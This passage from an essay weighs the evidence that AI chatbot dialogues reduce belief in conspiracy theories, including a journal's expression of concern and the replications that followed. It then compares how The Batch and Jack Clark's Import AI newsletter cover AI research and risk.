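In 2026 *Science* published an editorial expression of concern about the paper's data, a notice that warns readers while the journal investigates. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening described in the paper differed from the screening in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026. The number of participants in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the reduction in belief stayed at about 20 percent.

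Other experiments support this finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). This is the most useful support because his group is independent of the original team. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people that varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes a trial with 1,224 people in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reduced belief. The effect evidently doesn't depend on one special model, so the clip's reference to a "new" one is more misleading than it first appears.

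The researchers also put their chatbot online for anyone to try. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61 percent of the users he studied became less certain of the theory they had described, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments because it had no control group, the users had chosen to visit a site that promised to debunk their theories, and more of them reported having a doctorate than only a high school diploma.

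### Two newsletters

Two newsletters show how other roundups have dealt with limited space. The Batch, a weekly from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, ran throughout the columns' years. Its research items usually take a few hundred words and have fixed headings for how a system works, its results and why it matters. These headings make it harder for a writer to skip the method. The article on the dark lunar craters, for example, explained how the researchers had made their training images.

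Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, is longer and more opinionated. In the issues from late 2024, each item ran roughly 150 to 500 words. Clark often described what the researchers did, and nearly all items had a passage headed "Why this matters". Unlike the surviving "Perceptron" titles, his items were mostly about AI itself, such as tests of mathematical ability, training methods and new chips.

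Clark also regularly covered risk and policy. When the start-up Prime Intellect began training a model on computers at many sites, he pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can watch a few large clusters of chips. In *Import AI 388* he covered a study of 43 role-playing games about competition between AI developers, and used it to argue that good outcomes need more coordination than the industry now rewards. None of the nine subjects in the "Perceptron" titles is about safety, but an item on a walking robot could have discussed the robot's risks even if the title didn't mention them.

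The extra room lets a reader distinguish the paper from the writer's opinion of it. Apple researchers changed the details in a standard set of school mathematics problems and found that language models did worse, by up to 65 percent when the problems contained irrelevant information. They questioned whether the models could really reason. Clark reported this, then argued that the smaller drop in large models was "a very optimistic sign". He is not neutral, since he co-founded Anthropic, which sells large models, but readers could disagree with him because he had given them the result.

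Longer items can contain mistakes too. At the end of his item on Omni-Math, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, Clark points readers to the paper but gives the title of an unrelated one about positional encodings, which represent word order in a language model.
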